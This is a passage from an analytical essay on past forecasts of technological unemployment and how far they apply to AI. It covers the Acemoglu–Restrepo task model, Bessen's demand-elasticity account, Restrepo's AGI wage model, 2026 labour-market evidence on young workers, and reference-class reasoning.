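Five of these forecasts expected work to disappear or become very scarce, and all five were wrong. Of the nine that made a claim about timing, only Keynes's forecast of living standards was clearly right about it, and most of the others expected change too soon. One of the worst misses was a union leader's prediction that within thirty years 2 per cent of the world's workers might be enough to make all the goods anyone wanted. Rifkin quoted it with approval, according to Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. The thirty years ended in 2025, when farming alone still employed about a quarter of the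 world's workers.

The end of lamplighting is the simplest case of a correct forecast. Lamplighters walked the streets at dusk to light the gas lamps and came back at dawn to put them out. In his essay *A Plea for Gas Lamps*, the novelist Robert Louis Stevenson regretted that an electrician in a back office would soon light a whole city at once. Cities then installed far more street lamps than before, but this created no work for lamplighters because nobody had to light each one by hand. A few people still tend the gas lamps that London has kept.

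Most of the correct forecasts about particular occupations concerned people who did largely one task, such as spinning or connecting calls. Once a machine did that task, little of the job was left. The forecasts about bank tellers and radiologists were less accurate because the machines left people a good part of the work, and demand for that work could grow.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

The task model of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explains how whole occupations can disappear while people as a group still have plenty to do. In the model, the economy makes its output by completing a range of tasks, numbered from *N* − 1 to *N*. The newer and more complex tasks have the higher numbers, and people have a greater advantage over machines in them. Machines do the tasks up to *I*, and people do the rest, from *I* to *N*. Technology can change this in two ways:

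- Automation raises *I*, so machines take over tasks that people did. This is displacement.
- New tasks raise *N*, and people do them. This is reinstatement. The range is always one unit wide, so an old task that machines were doing drops out at the bottom.

In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task. Labour's share of national income is then *N* − *I*, and the wage is (*N* − *I*) × *Y*/*L*, where *Y* is output and *L* is the number of workers.

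Suppose people do 60 of every 100 tasks and machines then take over 6 of those. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 54 per cent. If the machines do the six tasks about 30 per cent more cheaply, output per worker rises by roughly 2 per cent and wages fall by about 8 per cent. Output per worker would have to rise by 11 per cent to keep wages level. In this model, wages are most at risk from machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies. The power loom of 1803 was one, as it was profitable only because hand weavers earned so much.

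If new tasks then raise *N* by the same amount, labour's share returns to 60 per cent and workers keep their full part of the gain in output. Investment can also raise wages. In the simplest version of the model, once investors have built enough machines to bring the return on capital back to its old level, wages are higher than before the automation, but labour's share is still 54 per cent. This resembles Allen's explanation of Engels' pause.

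The model doesn't guarantee that *N* will keep up with *I*. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that when automation makes labour cheap, inventors have less to gain from replacing people and more to gain from finding new uses for them. That may be true, but it could take a long time to help anyone. The simplest version of the model also assumes that any worker can do any of the tasks left to people, so it spreads the loss over everybody as a slightly lower wage. In practice, a hand spinner in Suffolk lost nearly all her wages.

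Forecasters could see the machines in front of them taking over tasks, but not the new tasks that would emerge for people. Mokyr and colleagues point out that early nineteenth-century economists essentially missed the new industries that invention would create. None of them foresaw, for example, that a hand-loom weaver's child might become a telegraph operator.

### How much of today's work is new

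*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to measure new tasks. It uses the US Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles that people write on their census forms. When clerks keep meeting a title that is not in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. They added "airplane designer" for the 1950 edition, "mental-health counselor" for 1970 and "technician, fingernail" for 2000. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions to find new titles and excluded those that only reworded old ones.

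They estimate that roughly 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles the bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

The 60 per cent estimate is approximate because the bureau does not count how many people have each job title. The researchers assumed that if 40 per cent of the titles in an occupation were new, 40 per cent of its workers were doing new work. They tested this on the 1940 census, for which people's own descriptions of their jobs survive. Occupations with more new titles did have more people in new work, but the difference was smaller than the assumption implies, so the estimate may be too high. A new title can also describe old work. "Sommelier", for example, entered the index only in 2010, long after restaurants began employing sommeliers.

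To find out which inventions create new work, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of jobs. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, because it might make that product better or more varied. A 1976 patent for processing mail automatically matched the tasks of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for repairing fingernails matched the services of beauty workers. The matching can be loose. For example, it linked a patent for a wash-and-wear coat to laundry workers, although the coat reduced the need for their work rather than doing it.

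New job titles appeared mainly in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected. Fewer new titles appeared in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports, and more appeared where population changes raised demand, as in personal services. Because new work also depended on demand, a forecaster who foresaw every invention would still have missed some of it.

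Autor and colleagues tentatively conclude that automation may have been outpacing the creation of new work since about 1980. Automation reduced employment in the affected occupations more strongly between 1980 and 2018 than between 1940 and 1980, while augmentation did not raise employment any more strongly than before. They are right to be cautious, because their patent measure is better at ranking occupations than at measuring how much each was affected. It also compares occupations with one another, so it cannot show whether the whole economy lost work. Total American employment grew by more than half between 1980 and 2018.

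The clearer change was in who got the new work. Before 1980 much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then most of it has been in well-paid professions, while people without a degree have found new work mainly in low-paid personal and health services. Schneider and Vipond cite an estimate that technology accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) finds that new technology raised demand throughout the twentieth century for occupations that required more education and paid more. This helps explain why Norway's young milkmaids, who could go back to school, did so much better than most displaced workers.

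### When demand is satisfied

New tasks explain why the whole economy kept its jobs, but not why employment in a single industry can rise for a century and then collapse. Bessen attributes that rise and collapse to a fall in the elasticity of demand, which is how much more people buy when prices drop.

Bessen's *Automation and jobs* recounts that the average American adult had one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century, while most people had full closets by the middle of the twentieth. A simple example shows how such growth in demand affects hours of work. Suppose buyers have many possible uses for cloth and buy it for every use that is worth more to them than the price. Suppose also that most uses have a low value and a few have a very high one, following an exponential distribution with an average of *m*. At a price *p*, buyers then take the fraction *e*^(−*p*/*m*) of all the cloth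 they could use (*e* is about 2.718), and the price elasticity of demand is *p*/*m*. If labour is the only cost and wages stay the same, the labour in each yard is proportional to the price. Total hours of work are then proportional to *p* × *e*^(−*p*/*m*), which is highest when the price equals *m*.

| Price | Elasticity | Cloth bought, as a share of the most people could use | Hours of work, as a share of the peak |
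|---|---|---|---|
| 3*m* | 3 | 5% | 41% |
| *m* | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| *m*/3 | 0.33 | 72% | 65% |
| *m*/10 | 0.1 | 90% | 25% |

Bessen proves that elasticity also passes from above 1 to below 1 under several other common distributions. He fitted one of them to American figures for cotton cloth, steel and cars, and it reproduced the rise and fall of employment in all three fairly well. Demand for cloth grew rapidly after mills adopted the power loom in 1814, for steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, and for cars after Ford's assembly line of 1913. Steel mills employed over 500,000 production workers in 1958 and 100,000 in 2011.

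Two rival explanations fit these industries less well. One is that jobs disappear when machines improve too fast, but output per hour in textiles and steel grew about as fast when employment was rising as when it was falling. The other is that people spend a smaller share of their money on basic goods as they grow richer, but this cannot explain why demand for cotton cloth soared in the nineteenth century, when incomes were also growing. Prices also changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American output per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight-hundredfold.

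Bessen's account is convincing for these three industries, but all three grew very large, so they cannot show how often demand starts out elastic. Demand for food, for example, was probably never elastic. Imports also caused some of the later job losses in textiles and steel. Forecasting is also difficult because nobody knows *m* in advance.

Recent studies of robots also give mixed results. Bessen lists one in which firms that adopted robots hired more people, two that found no effect on employment, and one, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, that found job losses. These findings can all be true, since a firm with robots may grow by taking customers from firms without them.

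In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), David Autor argued that when a machine takes over one step of a process, the steps people still do become more valuable, because each now contributes to more output. Workers' pay rises only if they do those remaining steps, if demand grows enough, and if newcomers cannot easily do the same work. Britain's hand-loom weavers met the first two conditions during their boom, but weaving was easy to take up, so newcomers crowded into the trade and the high pay did not last. Women who bound boots by hand did not gain, because they did not do the remaining steps.

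### The false-alarm story

Many writers take this history as proof that people have always feared machines and have always been wrong. According to Schneider and Vipond, most popular books on automation have an early chapter that moves quickly through thousands of years of poverty to the British inventions of the late 1700s. In these books, goods become cheaper, some people lose their jobs and others find new ones, and by the middle of the nineteenth century most people are much better off. Policy reports mention the past only briefly. Schneider and Vipond write that one from MIT put more than 60 per cent of employment in 2018 in work that had not been "invented" in 1940. That claim goes well beyond what the census titles can show, as the example of the sommeliers shows.

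The failed forecasts are also the ones people retell. Hinton's remark about radiologists is famous because it failed, while few people have heard that anyone foresaw the end of lamplighters. Retelling can also make a forecast more extreme. Mokyr and colleagues warn modern economists to be careful because even Ricardo was "so terribly wrong" about machinery and the demand for labour. Yet earlier in the same article they explain that Ricardo thought the harmful case was narrow and expected demand for labour to recover.

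The choice of cases can mislead in the opposite direction, by making severe job losses seem more typical than they were. Economists have studied spinners, boot binders and telephone operators because machines took their work, and occupations that changed gradually without much distress are less likely to be studied. Schneider and Vipond acknowledge that only a handful of studies have measured past technological unemployment.

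Timing has probably made the pessimists look worse than they were. Mokyr and colleagues observe that worry about technology often spreads when the economy is doing badly, as it did in the 1930s and late 1970s. Anyone who blamed machines for a slump was likely to look foolish when it ended, whatever effect the machines were having. In 1935 the economist Ewan Clague predicted that machines would go on displacing workers faster than employers took them back. He later ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics from 1946 to 1965, and its figures showed low unemployment for most of that time. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, judged better in 1939 when she wrote that unemployment had little to do with machines.

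Some warnings may have failed because people acted on them. According to Mokyr and colleagues, the Swing riots were one of the few cases in which political action slowed mechanisation. In a later example from Schneider and Vipond, strong unions in some countries held off layoffs for decades after shipping containers threatened dockers' jobs in the 1970s. Such a delay lets many workers retire before a machine takes their job. But policy explains few of the failures in the table. Britain avoided the predicted five million unemployed without restricting microchips, and the people behind the American tax cut of 1964 blamed unemployment on weak demand rather than automation.

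Even allowing for these biases in which predictions people remember, the forecasts of mass idleness were wrong, because total employment grew over two centuries. But that growth is little evidence of how existing workers fared. Mokyr and colleagues concluded that machines did not cause large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution, but their account of displaced workers covers hand-loom weavers and frame knitters and leaves out hand spinners, a far larger group. Schneider's evidence on spinning, most of it published later, makes that conclusion hard to accept. Mokyr and colleagues also describe the decline of the hand-loom weavers as mostly "a one-generation affair", which for a weaver of thirty meant the rest of his working life. Clague wrote more bluntly of such adjustments that in time the "surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death".

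Optimists also made mistakes. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that improvements in production seldom if ever harmed the labouring classes as a whole, even temporarily. By one estimate that Mokyr and colleagues cite, British real wages hardly rose before 1815 and were less than 30 per cent higher in the mid-1850s than in the 1780s, which means many workers died before they saw much benefit. Keynes's optimistic forecast about working hours has failed, and so has Tianyuan's about robots. Modern optimists often recommend retraining displaced workers, but Schneider and Vipond note that MIT researchers who favour retraining admit it has had relatively little success.

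## AI forecasts since 2023 and whether the record applies to them

Chatbots that could write, translate and program came into wide use in 2023, and forecasts that AI would take over office work soon followed. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites this warning. Amodei also told the news site Axios that unemployment might reach 10 to 20 per cent.

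### Forecasts about machines and forecasts about jobs

Most of the leading forecasts since 2023 concern what AI will be able to do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Two weeks later he interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) quote the heads of the investment firm BlackRock and the chipmaker Nvidia on jobs.

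| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | What will happen to jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | – | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100; if so, median date 2050 | – |
| Superforecasters, same survey | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median date 2047 | – |
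| Larry Fink of BlackRock, 2026 | – | This year's graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, 2026 | – | Talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense" |
| Dwarkesh Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027 | – |
| Ege Erdil, 27 November 2026 | About a 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Full automation, median date 2040 |

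The panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, after allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not arrive before 2100. The institute counts an AI system as AGI if it can beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the person, a price few employers would pay, and does not require it to do physical work such as cooking, cleaning or sewing.

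Patel also treats AI's capabilities separately from its effect on jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest on the podcast, disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, producing still better AI. Kokotajlo put the chance of one before 2029 above 50 per cent. Erdil's date for full automation is the closest to a forecast about jobs, although people might keep working even after machines could do everything.

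### Why history may carry over

Cheaper services could again raise demand. Many people who need a lawyer or a tutor cannot afford one. If AI halved the time a lawyer spent on a will, and the lower price led people to buy three times as many, lawyers would spend 50 per cent more hours on wills.

Like a radiologist's job, most office jobs combine many tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that most Danish employers in the occupations where chatbots are most useful have introduced them. According to a summary of the paper, these employers have mainly reorganised tasks and given staff new ones, such as overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems. Even in mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest, the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry.

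Adoption has been slow in most firms. In US Census Bureau surveys cited in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7 per cent of firms in September 2023 had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent had. The figure was 18 per cent when the question covered any business use. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment over the past six months, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it, and 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced it.

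Cost explains some of the delay. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. The study estimated that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This can be true only of some tasks, because a cost that halves every year falls a thousandfold in ten years. One argument in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, was that the Industrial Revolution required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower, and that AI will likewise be one change among many.

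Finally, people may want other people to do some kinds of work. Thompson and colleagues cite athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo doubts that this "human touch" would protect the jobs of doctors or therapists, since few parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child just because a machine provided it. He is probably right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but faster machines do not make a race between people less interesting.

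### Why it may not

Earlier machines left other tasks for people to do. A hand spinner's granddaughter could become a telephone operator, and an operator's daughter a typist, because no machine could do those jobs when they appeared. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their task model that people do the new tasks. A machine that could learn any task a person can learn could do the new tasks too, perhaps before many people had trained for them.

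Such a machine would also weaken the argument from demand. If it drew up the whole will, people could buy a hundred times as many wills without creating any work for lawyers. Jobs that combine many tasks would be safe only until the machine could do all of them.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and model how wages change as machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't yet do, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. The history of work since 1770 fits the first case, but it would also fit the second if machines have not yet come close to the limit.

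Adoption can also be fast where it costs little and the users understand the technology. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. This indicates how fast a willing employer can move, but not how fast a hospital or a law firm will, because an AI company is the easiest place to adopt AI. AT&T was also willing, but it took about sixty years to replace all its manual switchboards.

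### The horses

In Wassily Leontief's fable of 1966, a commission of horses meets in 1907 and sees no reason to worry. The figures at the time would have supported that view. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900. Railways had replaced horses on long journeys, but had also given them work carrying goods and passengers to and from stations. The number of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million around 1915 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Much of the decline came from owners breeding fewer foals, so counting only the horses put out of work would have missed most of it.

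One reply to the comparison with horses is that they had little to offer except the power to pull and carry, whereas people can learn new work. This explains why the tractor ended the farm horse's work, while the farmer's son could learn another job. The argument is less reassuring when the machine can also learn.

Another difference between people and horses is that people own property and vote. Leontief made the point about property himself when he said that a horse with shares would have done well. Property and votes could protect people's incomes, but they would not by themselves create a need for people's work.

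A third reply uses comparative advantage, Herbert Simon's reason for expecting people to keep their jobs. Comparative advantage did not keep horses in farm work, because although a horse could still do useful ploughing in 1950, on most farms its work was worth less than its feed and care. People also need a wage that covers their food and rent.

The number of horses in the United States has partly recovered, to between six and seven million. People keep most of them for riding, sport and company, for which a car is no substitute. This supports the argument that some work will remain because customers want a person to do it, but the number of horses is still only about a quarter of its peak.

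### Restrepo's model

Restrepo asks what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of work. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can replace a person at any task, including physical tasks with the help of machinery, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He then divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or its value will rise without limit. Producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science are his likely examples.
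- **Supplementary work** is useful, but the economy can grow for ever without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics.

Simon argued that machines and people would each specialise. Restrepo shows why this could not last for bottleneck work. Suppose machines made all the food and people did all the deliveries. The supply of food could keep doubling, but deliveries could not, because the number of people would stay about the same. The lack of deliveries would hold back growth, so it would be worth using some computing for them. Machines would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people might still do it alongside them.

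People's wages then depend on the cost of replacing them. If an hour of an accountant's work takes computing that could otherwise produce goods worth $30, no employer will pay her more than $30 an hour. If she can do several tasks, the one that takes the most computing sets her limit. Supplementary workers may earn less than their limit. If they cost more than the computing, employers would automate their work too.

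In the simplest case, all work is bottleneck work, computing grows, and each unit of computing produces one unit of output. People's work is measured by the amount of computing that would replace it.

| Computing | People's work | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

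Everyone in this economy could have a job, and no wage falls between the first row and the last, but output grows fiftyfold and all the gain goes to the owners of computers. The unemployment rate would not show this change. Restrepo's title comes from his remark that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in this future "we would not be missed". He suggests taxing the gains to pay everyone an income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing what it earns.

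Computing is still scarce by one of Restrepo's measures. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the economy's computers together perform 10^21, enough to match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. However, software does many tasks with far less computing than a brain uses, so wages in some occupations could reach their limit long before computers matched the combined capacity of all human brains.

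### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, produced everything the old way and earned their old wages. If the economy is competitive and already makes the best use of its resources, moving them could not raise total output. Workers outside the zone must therefore contribute, and earn, at least as much on average as those inside it.

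The argument works if the zone needs nothing scarce except labour. Horses could not have set up a zone without tractors, because they owned no land and people had better uses for the land that had been feeding the horses. Restrepo accepts that the argument could fail for wages if land or energy is scarce, but replies that wages and rents combined would still rise. That would help workers who own land more than workers who rent their homes.

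His starting point is also an economy with no computing, so the result does not show that workers would earn more than they do today. Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would gain. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks, and that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how income is shared. Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages does not necessarily contradict Restrepo, because wages could rise while people's remaining tasks were scarce and then fall back.

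If computing is the scarce resource, Restrepo expects machines to take over tasks gradually and total wages to rise throughout the transition. If computing is plentiful and AI is held back by a lack of new abilities, wages can change suddenly. A group of workers might earn a large premium for the last task machines cannot do, then lose it when a new model can do that task. Hand-loom weavers gained and lost a similar premium more slowly.

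Two papers question whether machines would ever do all the bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour would remain essential if there were even one essential physical task that computers could never do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit is the cost of having people check AI's output. Both objections could hold for a long time. American hospitals, for example, still need a doctor to sign off most scans. But Restrepo's model describes an end state, and the first objection fails if AI learns that physical task, while the second fails if AI becomes reliable at checking other AI.

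### Young workers in 2026

Unemployment in the United States was 4 per cent in November 2026, far below Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 per cent, although the five years he allowed do not end until 2030. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month instead of adding the expected 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. They cite researchers who calculate that the country has 1.5 million (about 4.5 per cent) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. Employers have reduced these jobs mostly by not hiring rather than by laying people off. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part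 of the gap.

The best-known evidence on young workers is a study of data from the payroll company ADP by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). Its August 2026 revision covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations rather than a decline in the exposed ones.

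The gap by the same measure was 15 per cent in July 2025. If it kept widening at that pace, it would reach 50 per cent in 2033, three years after the end of the five-year period in Amodei's forecast. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent across all ages.

There are good reasons to suspect that AI has contributed to the fall in entry-level hiring. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work, and it continued long after interest rates peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates are a poor explanation for it. But some of the employment gap for young workers opened before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for education. It is also larger in ADP's data than in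 national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have come to depend more on the method used, and they do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Other studies find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu studied unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree from June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to the rate for older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Fink's forecast for the year's graduates was therefore wrong, at least for the summer.

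In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, and found no effect on either. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after chatbots arrived, including in early-career jobs. In its first analysis, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the American labour market was stable. In October 2026 it still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

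The American results can be reconciled because someone who fails to get a programming job and becomes a shop manager counts as a loss in an exposed occupation but not as unemployed. The same thing happened when telephone companies stopped hiring young operators. English bootmaking also lost its new entrants before its experienced craftsmen.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that early findings in either direction are weak evidence, since lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data. The warning applies especially to the Danish study and the Census Bureau's survey, which describe what employers did with much less capable models than those on sale at the end of 2026.

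### Too soon and too late

Simon expected machines to do any human work by about 1980, which was far too early. Many recent forecasters have instead expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. In mathematics, as Patel recounts, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and struggled with school competitions in 2024. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

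The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also saw AI approach its forecast early. The panel forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3 hours 24 minutes. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues suggested that AGI might be a long way off, citing a reasoning test on which the best AI scored 16 per cent and people averaged 62 per cent. Models have since passed the human average.

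Some forecasts have been too early and others too late. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) recounts that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Forecasts about jobs have more often been too early. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he had expected AI to have displaced more workers by then. A forecaster who comes to expect AI sooner because of results in mathematics should therefore be careful about moving the date for job losses by the same amount.

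### Choosing the comparison

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being predicted, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. A forecast for a single occupation might use young telephone operators, who lost most of their jobs when a city switched to dialling, or radiologists, whose numbers kept growing despite Hinton's warning. A customer-service agent who answers the same few questions all day is more like an operator, while a lawyer whose work includes negotiating, appearing in court and reassuring clients is more like a radiologist.

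Past cases are a weaker guide to AI's effect on the whole economy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to compare AI's likely effect on society by 2040 with that of older technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would rank with electricity, 24 per cent with agriculture, and 11 per cent with the rise of human beings. The last two figures add up to about a one-in-three chance that AI would matter more than any machine of the past 250 years.

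A simple calculation shows how much a forecast depends on the class of past cases used. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The table applies this rule to severe, lasting loss of work caused by machines.

| Reference class | Cases | Severe loss of work | Chance next time |
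|---|---|---|---|
| Decades in Britain from the 1770s to the 2010s, counting only mass unemployment across the economy | 25 | 0 | 4% |
| The same decades, also counting the loss of hand spinning from the 1780s to the 1830s | 25 | 6 | 26% |
| Machines that could do nearly everything a kind of worker was hired or kept to do, with working horses as the only case | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Machines that can learn any task a person can | 0 | 0 | 50% |

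These percentages are not real forecasts, because decades are not independent trials, a single case barely makes a class, and the 50 per cent in the last row is what the rule gives when there is no evidence. They do show that the same history supports a chance of 4 per cent or 26 per cent, depending on whether the spinners are counted, and that it is no guide to a machine that can learn anything.

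A forecaster who is unsure which class AI belongs to can weight each class by its probability. Suppose the chance of severe job loss is 50 per cent if AI becomes able to learn any task and 4 per cent if it does not. With a one-in-five chance of such AI, close to the expert panel's figure for AGI by 2039, the overall chance is about 13 per cent. Someone closer to Patel's view might put the chance of such AI at four in five, and would get about 41 per cent from the same history.
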